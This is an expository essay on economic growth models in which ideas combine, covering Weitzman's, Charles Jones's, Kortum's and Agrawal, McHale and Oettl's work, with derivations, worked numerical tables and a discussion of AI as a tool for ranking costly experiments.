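In Weitzman's model, ideas make the economy more productive, and part of the extra output goes to research. Clancy compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has a fixed number of young. Similarly, each technology generates income that pays for the tests that produce a fixed number of further technologies.

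The growth rate follows from a few lines of algebra. Tsur and Zemel write output as Y = F(K, AL), where K is capital and L is the constant number of workers. Ideas, represented by A, multiply L because they make each worker more productive. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Research receives a share s of output, and new capital receives a share s_K.

1. In the long run, capital and ideas grow at the same rate, g. New capital per period is s_K·Y, so K = s_K·Y/g.
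2. New ideas per period are s·π'(0)·Y, so A = s·π'(0)·Y/g.
3. Put both into the production function. Because of constant returns, the common factor Y/g comes out in front: Y = (Y/g) · F(s_K, s·L·π'(0)).
4. Cancel Y, and g = F(s_K, s·L·π'(0)).

This is Weitzman's long-run growth rate, which depends on saving, research spending, the number of workers and the slope π'(0), but not on the number of possible ideas. If F has the standard Cobb-Douglas form, a constant times K^α·(AL)^(1−α), and capital receives a third of income (α = 1/3), doubling π'(0) makes growth permanently about 59 percent faster.

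Economists before Weitzman had mostly assumed steady growth, as Romer did by setting φ to 1. Weitzman derived it from the way ideas combine. In his model, φ goes to zero in the limit when research effort is measured in goods and money. This is consistent with Romer's value of 1, which applies when effort is measured in people, because each researcher has more equipment and materials to work with as the economy gets richer.

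He still needed an assumption with much the same effect. π'(0) has to stay constant however much the stock grows, and nothing guarantees that it will.

The formula also implies that growth depends on the number of workers, L. A country with twice as many workers would grow faster forever, and a growing population would make growth speed up every year. Output per person has instead grown steadily while population rose a great deal. Measured declines in research productivity, which imply a φ below 1 for a given number of researchers, also count against this version of the model. These problems cast doubt on the claim that income from ideas pays for just enough research to keep growth steady, but they don't affect the argument that possible ideas become abundant.

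### When research is not worth paying for

Weitzman took the share of output that goes to research as given, but in Tsur and Zemel's extension a regulator chooses it. Households pay for research through taxes, because ideas are a public good, and the regulator sets the tax to make people as well off as possible over time. The regulator may then decide that research isn't worth its cost, even with an unlimited supply of possible ideas.

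The condition for growth compares the long-run return on investment with people's impatience. Let ρ be the rate at which people discount the future. With the Cobb-Douglas production function, and with θ for the constant that sets the scale of output, the long-run return on capital is

r∞ = θα · [(1 − α)/α · L·π'(0)]^(1−α)

Sustained growth is possible only if r∞ is above ρ, and the growth rate is then (r∞ − ρ)/σ, where σ measures how reluctant people are to accept uneven consumption over time. (Tsur and Zemel's r∞ is an interest rate, unrelated to the returns parameter r.) If the first dollar spent on a possible idea adds only a little to its chance of success, π'(0) is low and usable ideas are expensive. The return on investment is then low, and an impatient society would rather consume than invest.

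With made-up values of α = 1/3, a return of 6 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and σ = 2, the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year. If π'(0) falls to a third of its initial value, the return drops to 2.9 percent, which is below the discount rate, so research ends and growth stops. If society instead kept spending the same shares of output, as in Weitzman's version, growth would slow to 0.7 percent but continue. Assuming fixed spending shares therefore leaves out much of the danger from falling research productivity.

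Meeting this condition isn't always enough for growth to start. For each initial stock of ideas, Tsur and Zemel find a minimum amount of capital that an economy may also need. With few ideas, Φ is high, and a poor economy may never reach the point where research is worthwhile. They conclude that outside capital could start growth in such a country. It would not help a country that fails the first condition, perhaps because of corruption, weak property rights or a poor capacity to use research. That country would have to change its institutions first.

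The best path for an economy that can grow goes to extremes. If it has a lot of capital compared with its ideas, it spends its entire output on research and lives off its capital until the two are in balance. If it has little capital, it does no research until it has built up more. Some economies research at the maximum rate for a while, then stop abruptly and stagnate. No country behaves like this, but the model produces these extremes because doubling research spending always doubles the number of ideas found, so there is no reason to spread research out over time. If laboratories duplicated each other's work when they expanded too quickly (a λ below 1), spending more evenly would be better.

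The long-run spending shares are also hard to believe. They are proportional to the shares of ideas and capital in production, so with α at one third, society should spend twice as much on research as on new capital. In the numerical example, that is 17 percent of output for research and 8 percent for capital. Real economies spend much more on buildings and machines than on research. They may badly underinvest in research, but "knowledge" in this model also includes skills, so much spending on education would count as research.

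### If combining becomes costlier or cheaper

This analysis assumes that π'(0) is constant. In the illustrative function, π'(0) equals the maximum success probability divided by c, so a lower success rate and a more expensive test have the same effect on growth. Halving the success rate or doubling the cost of a test doubles the cost of a usable idea in the limit.

Weitzman considered what happens if combining ideas gets harder or easier as the stock of ideas grows. According to Clancy, growth can halt if combining ideas gets steadily harder and ideas are important enough for progress. If it gets easier, growth can become infinite. Between these cases, growth can remain steady and exponential.

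Small changes in how the cost per usable idea moves are enough to shift an economy from one case to another. Suppose that research budgets keep pace with the stock of ideas, which at first grows by 2 percent a year. If the cost is constant, the stock doubles every 35 years. If the cost rises by 10 percent with every doubling, the first doubling takes 36 years and the tenth takes 86, and the growth rate drifts towards zero. If the cost falls by 10 percent instead, the first doubling takes 33 years and each later one takes nine tenths as long as the one before. This is finite-time growth, because the stock would become infinite after about 330 years. A historian with a century of data would struggle to tell either the rising-cost or the falling-cost case from the steady one.

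Clancy's proviso about the importance of ideas follows from the growth formula, g = F(s_K, s·L·π'(0)). As π'(0) goes to zero, g approaches F(s_K, 0), which is what capital could produce without ideas or the workers who use them. Growth stops if that output is zero, as it is with Cobb-Douglas production, but if machines can substitute for ideas, the economy can keep growing by building more machines.

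The formula puts a similar condition on explosive growth. When π'(0) becomes very large, growth is infinite only if an unlimited supply of ideas could produce unlimited output from a given amount of capital. If each unit of output also needs a certain amount of equipment, the economy can't grow faster than it can build equipment, however easily it can produce ideas.

Theory alone can't settle whether the cost of a usable idea rises or falls, and the answer may depend on which ideas people combine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) keeps Weitzman's comparison with pollination, but in its model a researcher is less likely to make a discovery the further apart the two ideas are. If people use up the close pairs first, the cost could rise even as the number of untested pairs grows rapidly. Weitzman's basic model rules this out by giving every pair the same π.

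### What the combinations still do

The growth formula has no term for the number of combinations, and it would be the same if ideas combined in threes or fours instead of pairs. Jones finds it "somewhat disappointing and puzzling" that a theory that starts from combinations gives combinatorics essentially no formal role in setting the growth rate.

This description is fair, but combinations still matter because they keep the supply of possible ideas growing faster than the stock. The cost of a usable idea can then settle at its minimum instead of rising as researchers run out of things to test. Combinations also determine the threshold and how soon the limit binds. But any other process that supplied enough possible ideas would work as well in the long run. Steady growth is therefore not evidence that ideas combine, in pairs or otherwise.

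Jones's complaint is stronger when applied to choice. In Weitzman's basic model, a possible idea either becomes usable or fails, all usable ideas add equally to the stock, and researchers can't tell in advance which pairs are promising. So once there are enough possible ideas to fill the capacity to process them, having more to choose from adds nothing. But a plant breeder with room for ten crosses would much rather pick from a million candidates than from a hundred, as long as some are better than others and she has some way of recognizing the better ones.

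## When combinations differ in quality

In Weitzman's basic model, the candle and the light bulb each add one usable idea to the stock. But as Matt Clancy points out in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, people wanted the light bulb because it was a better source of light than the candle, not because it gave them a second one. Most technologies are similar in that the best version matters much more than the others. A breeder looking for the best wheat, for example, has little use for the second best.

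Jones instead gives every combination a productivity, which is very low for Akerlof's chicken ice cream and very high for a few combinations. For each good, people use only the most productive combination found so far. Progress therefore requires finding a better one, and combinations that fall short add nothing, however many there are.

Jones calls the combinations "recipes" and their elements "ingredients". Once researchers have evaluated N ingredients, they know the productivity of all K = 2^N recipes those ingredients can make.

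Jones also assumes that each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. In his account, the distribution covers every recipe that anyone could ever make, and discoveries only change which recipes are within reach. The smartphone was therefore already in the distribution in 1850, although nobody could have invented it then.

### The odds of beating the best

If researchers have evaluated K recipes and try one more, the chance that it beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of recipe quality. Jones explains this with record temperatures. If a town has temperature readings for 999 earlier days and its climate has no trend or seasons, today is one of 1,000 days that are equally likely to be the hottest, so the chance of a record is 1 in 1,000. This holds whether the town's weather is mild or wildly variable.

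This is the average chance before anyone looks at the records. Someone who knows the current record can do better, because the earlier days may have been unusually hot or cool. Jones's theorem covers this case. Let T(x) be the chance that a single recipe has a productivity above x, and let Z be the productivity of the best recipe so far. T(Z) is then the chance that the next recipe beats it. As K grows, the product K · T(Z) settles into a fixed distribution with a mean of 1. The proof takes three steps:

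1. K · T(Z) is at least m exactly when none of the K recipes falls in the top m/K of the distribution.
2. A single recipe misses that top slice with probability 1 − m/K, so all K miss it with probability (1 − m/K)^K.
3. As K grows, this approaches e^(−m).

After a million recipes, for example, the next one has on average a one-in-a-million chance of beating the best so far. The chance exceeds three in a million only about 5 percent of the time (e^(−3)).

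The theorem assumes little about the distribution beyond continuity, so in this sense good ideas get harder to find at the same pace whatever the distribution. Distributions differ in how much the best recipe improves as the odds of beating it fall.

### How much better the best recipe gets

Take the exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−θx). A larger θ makes high productivities rarer. The theorem then gives the size of the best recipe, with "log" meaning the natural logarithm:

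1. K · e^(−θZ) = ε, where ε is a random number with a mean of 1.
2. Take logs and rearrange: Z = (log K − log ε)/θ.
3. As K grows, log K grows without limit while log ε stays about the same size, so Z is approximately log K/θ.
4. Put in K = 2^N, and Z is approximately N · log 2/θ.

The best productivity therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, but the share of recipes above a given productivity halves each time that productivity rises by log 2/θ. Each ingredient therefore raises the best productivity by log 2/θ. If N grows by 3 percent a year, the best productivity does too.

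With a normal distribution, finding a better recipe gets harder more quickly. In Clancy's example, productivity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Researchers starting from a productivity of 0 have to try two recipes on average to find a better one, but they have to try about six starting from 1 and more than three million starting from 5. He finds the normal distribution plausible because it appears when many separate influences are averaged.

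The table gives the approximate productivity of the best recipe for four distributions, each in its simplest form. Each value is the productivity that one recipe in K exceeds. The units differ between rows, so only changes along a row are meaningful.

| Distribution | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 400 | N = 800 | Growth if N grows at a steady rate g_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 139 | 277 | 555 | Steady, at g_N |
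| Normal | 11.5 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 33.2 | Steady, at g_N/2 |
| Lognormal | 97,000 | 14 million | 14 billion | 250 trillion | Accelerating |
| Gompertz | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | Linear, so the growth rate falls towards zero |

In the exponential row, productivity doubles whenever N doubles. In the normal row, it rises by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2, so N has to quadruple for productivity to double. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has such a thin tail that each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 to productivity.

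The lognormal row shows how much growth depends on the choice of distribution. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normal. This tends to happen when many influences multiply each other, whereas a normal distribution tends to appear when they add up. Jones's model gives steady growth if each ingredient of a recipe adds a little to its productivity, but accelerating growth if each improves it by a percentage. Nobody has measured the distribution of all possible technologies, and researchers have seen least of the very best recipes, which matter most here.

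Jones also derives a general condition, based on the percentage by which the chance of beating x falls when x rises by 1 percent. In the exponential case with θ = 1, the fall is about 10 percent at x = 10 and about 20 percent at x = 20, so it grows in proportion to x. In the normal case it grows roughly with the square of x. Combinatorial growth gives steady productivity growth only if this percentage fall grows like some power of x, and the growth rate is then g_N divided by the exponent. The fall grows too slowly for the lognormal and too fast for the Gompertz to meet this condition.

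Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, gets steady growth without combinations. He lets the number of draws grow exponentially and takes them from a Pareto distribution, whose thick tail makes doubling the best productivity equally difficult at every level. His improvements are on average a constant percentage, so a constant flow of them is enough, whereas Jones's get proportionally smaller and have to arrive in growing numbers. Patent counts can help test this difference. Kortum justified the Pareto in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), where he argued that if patenting is flat while productivity grows steadily, the average patent must be a constant percentage improvement, and proved that only Pareto distributions allow this.

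### How large a recipe can be

The number of ideas that can be combined at once matters a great deal in Jones's model, though it made no difference in Weitzman's limit. If recipes could contain only two ingredients, 800 ingredients would make 319,600 recipes, and the best of that many exponential draws is about 12.7, compared with 555 when recipes can be any size. Each doubling of N would then add about 1.4 to productivity, and the growth rate would fall towards zero. A limit of ten ingredients per recipe, or a thousand, would only postpone this slowdown, because the number of recipes would eventually grow like a power of N instead of doubling with each new ingredient.

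Jones's result therefore depends on recipes getting larger as the number of available ingredients grows. If all subsets count equally, the typical recipe uses 50 ingredients when 100 are available and 5,000 when 10,000 are available. Some modern products are that complicated, such as the chip-making machine with its 5,000 suppliers. But a random set of 5,000 ingredients seems unlikely to be as promising as a random set of three.

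*Variety, Complexity and Economic Development* (2019) uses a more plausible rule. Each capability has a probability ρ of fitting into a viable product, so a combination of s capabilities is viable with probability ρ^s. If ρ is 10 percent, a combination of three has one chance in a thousand of being viable, and a combination of 50 has practically none. With N capabilities, the average number of viable combinations of all sizes is (1 + ρ)^N. For 100 capabilities that is about 13,800 out of 10^30 possible combinations, and the typical viable combination contains about nine capabilities.

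This hardly weakens Jones's argument. Each new ingredient now adds 10 percent to the number of viable recipes instead of doubling it, but log K still rises in proportion to N. With an exponential tail, the best productivity would be about a seventh of what it was in the table, and its growth rate would be the same. Jones notes that his argument doesn't depend on the number 2. But the typical viable recipe still gets larger as the number of ingredients grows, so a fixed limit on recipe size would still end steady growth.

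### The growth rate

To turn this into a forecast of economic growth, Jones needs to know how fast N grows. He uses the research production function with N as the stock, so that N grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. For the tail he uses the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x^β). With β = 1 this is the exponential distribution, and with β = 2 the tail behaves much like that of a normal distribution. Output per person then grows in the long run at

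g = λ · g_L / (β(1 − φ))

Here g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. It equals the population growth rate in Jones's model because he assumes that researchers are a constant share of the population. If g_L is 3 percent a year, λ = 1 and φ = 0, output per person grows by 3 percent a year when β = 1 and by 1.5 percent when β = 2.

The formula allows research to get easier in one way while it gets harder in another. A positive φ means that experience helps researchers evaluate new ingredients, while β measures how quickly good recipes become rare. With β = 2 and φ = 0.5, these effects cancel, and growth is the same as with β = 1 and φ = 0. So an economist who observes only growth and the number of researchers can't tell whether ideas are getting harder to find because good recipes quickly become rare or because ingredients are getting harder to evaluate.

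Combinations alone don't sustain a steady growth rate. If the number of researchers stopped rising and φ were 0, researchers would evaluate the same number of new ingredients every year. The number of recipes would still double at regular intervals, but productivity would rise by a fixed amount each year with an exponential tail and by less and less with a normal one. Its growth rate would fall towards zero in both cases.

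A market economy might not reach the growth rate in the formula, even if the number of researchers keeps growing. With an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best and second-best recipes is always 1/θ, so the best recipe's percentage advantage shrinks as recipes improve. In the table, where θ is 1, the advantage falls from 1.4 percent at N = 100 to 0.2 percent at N = 800. If competition from the second-best recipe limits what the owner of the best one can charge, the reward for research falls towards zero and growth slows. Jones shows that the best allocation of resources would still sustain growth, so the problem lies in how the market pays for ideas. He leaves a theory of stable profits in such an economy to future work.

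### Who evaluates all the recipes?

The number of recipes can grow so fast in Jones's model because evaluating them takes almost no effort. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, a researcher evaluates a fixed number of ingredients a year. The 11th ingredient adds 1,024 recipes to evaluate and the 101st adds about 10^30, but both take the researcher the same time.

In Clancy's reading of the model, people first sort through all the combinations without using any resources, then spend resources developing the promising ones. He argues that growth would slow if testing each combination took resources, because research budgets grow exponentially at best and the number of combinations grows faster.

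Suppose, for example, that the total number of tests grows by 4 percent a year and productivities are exponentially distributed with θ = 1. The best productivity then rises by 0.04 each year. When it is 10, it grows by 0.4 percent a year. It takes 250 years to reach 20, and by then the growth rate has halved to 0.2 percent.

The example is optimistic because it assumes that the number of tests keeps growing by 4 percent. In Weitzman's model, the money for tests comes from output. If the workforce is constant and research receives a fixed share of output, the budget grows only as fast as productivity, which grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. The annual number of tests then barely increases, and productivity rises with the logarithm of time. Steady growth is therefore possible with either Weitzman's costly tests or Jones's thin tail alone, but the two together end it.

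Clancy hopes that thick tails might help. If very productive ideas are common enough, growth could be faster than exponential and could pay for an ever wider search. But Jones derives that faster growth by assuming that sorting is free. If every test instead costs money and the tail is Pareto, with a chance x^(−β) of exceeding x, the best of K recipes grows with K^(1/β). With a constant workforce, output then pays for exponential growth in tests only if β is 1, and for explosive growth only if β is below 1. A Pareto distribution with a β of 1 or less has an infinite mean. The growth rate would still fall towards zero with the lognormal, which produced sharp acceleration in the table.

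### Discarding recipes without testing them

Jones replies that perhaps only the good ideas take time to evaluate. He compares researchers to chess grandmasters, who often find the move that a computer chooses after searching billions of positions, even though the number of possible lines of play multiplies with every move they look ahead.

The model supports part of this reply. A new ingredient doubles the number of recipes from K to 2K. Each new recipe has a chance between 1/(2K) and 1/K of setting a record, and these chances add up to about 0.69 records per ingredient, regardless of K. If researchers had to spend time only on recipes that beat the current best, each new ingredient would always take the same amount of work. Jones's assumption about the researcher's workload is therefore consistent, as long as something else identifies the record-breaking recipes.

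That proviso is hard to meet. With 100 ingredients already evaluated, the next one adds 10^30 new recipes and, on average, 0.69 improvements. A filter that wrongly passed one bad recipe in a billion would leave 10^21 to test. To keep the workload constant, the filter's error rate would also have to halve with every new ingredient.

Clancy's estimate of the number of real ingredients makes this look even harder. The US patent office divides technology into more than 150,000 detailed subclasses. If each counts as one ingredient, there are roughly 10^45,000 combinations, and keeping only one in a billion would remove just nine of the 45,000 zeros. He suspects that people will eventually be unable to organize the possibilities well enough, even if they still can today.

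Chess is also an easier problem than invention. The number of kinds of pieces stays the same however long a line of play gets, and players can study old games to learn which moves tend to be good. Grandmasters can ignore most lines because positions resemble each other, so a move that lost a queen in one position will probably lose one in a similar position. Inventors can ignore most recipes in the same way only if recipes resemble each other too.

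### If recipes resemble each other

Jones's theorem assumes that the productivities of recipes are independent draws. Knowing everything about a thousand recipes would then not help researchers predict the next one, even if it differed from one of them by a single ingredient. Researchers might still have a quick way of inspecting each recipe, but they could never safely skip one without inspecting it. Poincaré's account, in which sterile combinations don't even enter the mind, would be impossible. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it also undermines the best defence of free sorting.

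Jones acknowledges that recipes with many ingredients in common may have related productivities, and he leaves the question for later work. He expects his result to hold if the resemblance fades quickly, because a block of similar recipes can then count as roughly one draw. Suppose every block contains a million recipes. Dividing K by a million has the same effect as removing 20 ingredients, since 2^20 is about a million. That loss is serious at N = 30 but trivial at N = 10,000, and it doesn't change long-run growth. Sorting would also take a millionth of the work, but there would still be far too many recipes to test.

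Stronger resemblance would solve the sorting problem, but it would also change the explanation of growth. If each ingredient added or subtracted a fixed amount of productivity in every recipe that contained it, the best recipe would include all the helpful ingredients and none of the harmful ones. With 100 ingredients, 100 tests would be enough to find the best of 10^30 recipes. The best productivity would still rise in proportion to N, so steady growth in N would still produce steady growth in productivity, at the same rate as with an exponential tail. But this growth would not depend on the enormous number of combinations, and an economist could not distinguish the two cases from growth rates alone.

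Real technologies presumably lie between these extremes. A better mirror will improve many optical machines, but parts that work well separately can fail together. Suppose each ingredient has a fixed effect on a recipe's productivity, and each pair of ingredients has an additional fixed effect. With 100 ingredients, researchers would need to measure 100 single effects and 4,950 pair effects, which they could do with about 5,000 well-chosen, accurate tests. They could then calculate the productivity of any of the 10^30 recipes without making it. Finding the best one would still be computationally hard, because no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly.

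## Finding the useful combinations

A laboratory may have the money, staff and time for a thousand experiments but not know which ones to run. A larger budget would pay for more experiments, but the researchers would still be guessing. To search well, they have to know of the ideas that might go together and pick out the promising combinations.

Missing knowledge could have stopped the invention of the microprocessor, which needed three people. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor joined him in developing it, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the writer Michael Malone, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

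### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008), not to be confused with the Charles Jones of the recipe model, uses Malone's story in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* to introduce a general problem. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones points out that one first has to climb up their backs, and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. Each generation has to start from the bottom because an education can't be handed over the way a machine can be sold.

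People can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also learn a narrower field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. To find out what inventors do, Jones analysed 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. He measured specialization by how rarely solo inventors switch fields from one patent to the next. He measured how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

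| | Change over time | Fields with more underlying knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 to 2.33 | Larger teams |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches fields | Down about 6 percent per decade | Lower |
| Age at first patent | Up about 0.66 years per decade | Almost the same |

The ages are the weakest part of the data. Jones took them from a public website of birth dates, which gave a unique match for about a quarter of the inventors he looked up. The matched inventors were not a random sample. He also had to guess which patents were people's first, so he kept only inventors who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35. This restriction limits how far the average age could differ between fields.

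Surprisingly, though, inventors in fields with more to learn don't start later. Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If a field takes more effort to learn, fewer people enter it, and those who do face less competition. People choose among fields in this way until all fields offer similar lifetime incomes. In his model, people with similar expected incomes get similar amounts of education, so those in harder fields learn a smaller part of their subject.

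In his growth model, researchers with narrower expertise have fewer ideas, which affects growth in the same way as a lower φ, the exponent on the stock of ideas in the research production function. Research can therefore get harder even if good ideas are not running out.

The blog post *against the burden of knowledge* argues that new theories often make old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers once spent their lives learning Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, but after Copernicus they could improve the new model without it. People can also use tools they don't understand, as when a software entrepreneur buys a laptop without studying chip design. The post says researchers are getting older and teams larger because academic institutions have decayed, with cautious reviewers favouring established people and labour-intensive projects.

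The point about tools is a good one, since tools let a researcher benefit from far more knowledge than she has learned. The Copernicus example is less convincing. As a commenter on the post replied, physics students still begin with Newton, and anyone who wants to replace a theory must first master it to show that the new one is better. Academic decay doesn't fit the patents well either, because Jones found larger teams in every category of patent owner, including companies and governments. It also wouldn't explain why teams are larger where there is more underlying knowledge, although expensive equipment might.

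### From reachable ideas to discoveries

Three economists combine this limit on access with the combinatorics of the earlier models. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, suppose that a researcher can reach only part of the world's stock of A ideas:

1. She can reach A^h ideas, where h is between 0 and 1. Reaching an idea means knowing it or being able to find it when she needs it.
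2. These ideas make Z = 2^(A^h) combinations.
3. In each period, she makes β(Z^θ − 1)/θ discoveries.

(Agrawal and colleagues write the access exponent as φ, which already has another meaning in the research production function, so it appears here as h. Their β and θ are also unrelated to the parameters of Charles Jones's distributions.)

β sets the scale, and θ describes how far discoveries keep up with the number of combinations. When Z is large, 1 percent more combinations bring about θ percent more discoveries. When θ is zero, the formula in step 3 would divide zero by zero. But for very small θ, Z^θ is approximately 1 + θ · log Z, so the number of discoveries approaches β · log Z.

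The table uses h = 0.5 and β = 1.

| | A = 100 | A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas within reach | 10 | 100 |
| Combinations | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Discoveries per period if θ = 0 | 6.9 | 69 |
| Discoveries per period if θ = 0.1 | 10 | 10,230 |

With θ at zero, the researcher makes about 0.69 discoveries for each idea within reach. The logarithm cancels the combinatorial explosion, leaving the standard research production function with φ equal to h. The burden of knowledge then determines how much past ideas help.

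Better access therefore raises long-run growth. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and they don't duplicate each other's work. If better literature search raises h from 0.5 to 0.6, long-run growth in ideas rises from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. A higher β, by contrast, produces more discoveries from a given stock of ideas but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that h stays below 1, which is reasonable for people, who can't keep up with everything. A system that could draw on the whole stock of ideas would have an h of 1. If θ is zero, this is Romer's case, in which a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. But drawing on an idea requires being able to use it, so reading every paper wouldn't be enough to bring h to 1.

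Teams also give researchers access to more ideas. If two researchers each have 100 ideas and none overlap, together they have 200 to combine. With θ at zero, they make about 139 discoveries, the same total as if they had worked separately. With θ at 0.1, they make more than 10 million together, compared with about 20,000 separately. In this model, people who are good at finding combinations benefit much more from teams.

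### Does search eventually fail?

Any positive θ, even 0.1, leads to explosive growth if it lasts. The stock's growth rate is the number of discoveries divided by A. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with A^h, discoveries eventually grow faster than A, however small θ is.

The growth rate can take a long time to start rising. With θ at 0.1 and a single researcher, it falls from 10 percent per period at a stock of 100 ideas to a low of 7.4 percent at about 530, then rises to 102 percent at 10,000. If θ is 0.01, the growth rate keeps falling until the stock reaches about 53,000, and if θ is 0.001, until it reaches about 5.3 million. A long decline in research productivity is therefore compatible with a small positive θ. Once the growth rate starts rising, the stock becomes infinite in finite time, even if the number of researchers never changes.

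Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that θ falls towards zero as the stock grows. They reason that the search space eventually becomes too complex for any search technology, and that unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model and any actual economy. The first claim could support the assumption, but they assert it without deriving it. Wanting a well-behaved model is a reason to choose the assumption, but it is little evidence of what search technology can do.

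The assumption also isn't strong enough to prevent explosive growth. Doubling the number of ideas within reach squares the number of combinations, so Z^θ stays the same only if θ halves. Suppose θ falls more slowly, from 0.1 at 10,000 ideas to 0.01 at 100 million. Researchers can then reach a hundred times as many ideas, and discoveries per researcher rise from 10,230 to about 10^32. If θ keeps falling at this pace, it approaches zero, but growth still explodes. To prevent that, θ has to fall roughly as fast as the number of reachable ideas rises.

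Nobody could make 10^32 discoveries, because each takes time to check and write up. This is a better argument against a lasting explosion from a fixed number of researchers, but it relies on Weitzman's limit on processing ideas, which would apply even if search were effortless.

In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, a new AI technology raises θ for a while, and growth then returns to its old long-run rate. The stock of ideas could still grow enormously before then. At a stock of 10,000 ideas, one researcher with a θ of 0.1 would double the stock in a single period.

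### Rugged landscapes

Agrawal and colleagues suggest a deeper basis for θ, using the biologist Stuart Kauffman's work on "rugged landscapes". They write each combination as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every idea it includes. Each string is a location in the landscape, and the height at that location is the combination's value. Inventors start from a combination that works and search nearby for a more valuable one.

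The simplest method is to add or remove one idea at a time. With 100 ideas within reach, this gives 100 neighbouring combinations to try, so the number searched grows only in proportion to the number of reachable ideas. Discoveries grow in the same way when θ is zero. Agrawal and colleagues interpret a positive θ as the ability to search a larger share of the possible combinations.

How well one-step search works depends on how much the ideas interact. If they don't interact, an inventor can reach the highest point one step at a time. If the value of each idea depends on many others, the landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks. For example, putting a jet engine on a propeller plane without changing the airframe may make the plane worse, and so may changing the airframe without the engine. One-step search stops there, even though changing both would help.

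At the extreme, each combination's value is independent of the others, as in Charles Jones's theorem. A combination is then a peak if it is better than all 100 of its neighbours, and the probability of that is 1 in 101. About 10^28 of the 2^100 combinations are therefore peaks, and almost all of them are poor places to stop.

Agrawal and colleagues expect deep learning to be especially useful on very rugged landscapes, because it can find patterns in data with many interacting variables. This can be true only up to a point. Prediction is most useful where there are patterns too complicated for people to see, but no method of prediction can help if the values of different combinations are fully independent.

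The landscape also gives a better reason for θ to fall. Suppose a search tool lets inventors change two ideas at once. With 100 reachable ideas, they can search 5,050 combinations, which is the total number of combinations raised to the power θ = 0.12. With 10,000 reachable ideas, they can search about 50 million, but θ is below 0.003. θ also falls if the tool allows any other fixed number of changes. To keep θ constant, inventors would have to change more ideas at once as the stock grew.

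But a falling θ again does not guarantee stable growth. If a fixed share of the searched combinations work and checking them is free, discoveries grow with the square of the number of reachable ideas when inventors can change two ideas at once, and with its cube when they can change three. With h at 0.5, φ then rises from 0.5 to 1 with two changes and to 1.5 with three. A modest improvement in search would be enough for explosive growth. In practice, combinations further from anything that works will probably fail more often, and someone has to pay for the tests.

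### Ranking costly tests

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation*, compare a prediction model to a map of the landscape, drawn from data on past successes and failures. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company that uses AI to search for drugs. By one estimate, there are more than 10^60 possible small organic molecules. Under a programme announced in 2017, university researchers submit a protein they want a drug to bind to, and Atomwise sends them 72 candidate compounds to test. In return, the company can use the results to improve its predictions. Failed tests are therefore useful too, whereas in Weitzman's model a failure adds nothing to the stock.

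The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) developed this into a model of search with costly tests in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. They assume that an innovator is looking for a single success, such as one drug that works. The prediction model gives every combination a probability of success, and every test costs the same. The best strategy is to test the most promising combination first and work down the list, stopping after a success or when the next test would cost more than its expected payoff.

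The table gives three made-up lists of predictions. A success adds 1 to the total value and each test subtracts 0.05, so a combination is worth testing if its chance of success is at least 5 percent.

| Predictions | Chances worth testing | Most tests | Chance of finding a success | Average number of tests | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5% | 6 | 37% | 4.8 | 0.13 |
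| Sharper | 30 and 15% | 2 | 40.5% | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Wider | 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5% | 8 | 51% | 5.7 | 0.23 |

Better predictions can therefore reduce or increase the demand for tests. With the sharper list, the innovator can rule out most of the original candidates, while the wider one includes candidates that previously looked hopeless. Both lists raise profits and the chance of success.

Better predictions can lead to fewer discoveries. If the sharper list contained only the 30 percent candidate, the innovator would run only one test. Expected profit would rise to 0.25, almost twice the original figure, but the chance of finding a success would fall from 37 to 30 percent. Measuring whether AI makes research more productive therefore requires counting both discoveries and tests.

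Ranking also makes the number of combinations matter, unlike in Weitzman's limit, because the top-ranked candidates may be better when the pool is larger.

There is a ceiling on this gain, because a probability of success can't exceed 100 percent. In the earlier example with tests at $1 million each, perfect predictions would reduce the cost of a usable idea from $100 million to $1 million. After that, the number of usable ideas could grow only as fast as the number of tests. (If some usable ideas are much better than others, prediction can also improve their quality, and this ceiling doesn't apply to that.)

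Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They treat prediction and testing as complements, so laboratories may miss much of the benefit of better predictions unless they invest in testing. The speed of tests matters as well as their number. If tests are slow, as drug trials are, an innovator may have to run several at once and lose the chance to stop after the first success. With the original list, running a fifth test alongside the first four would add only 4.2 percentage points to the chance of success, less than the 5 points needed to cover its cost. The innovator would therefore run four tests, with a 30 percent chance of success. Faster tests would make it practical to run them one after another, as in the table.

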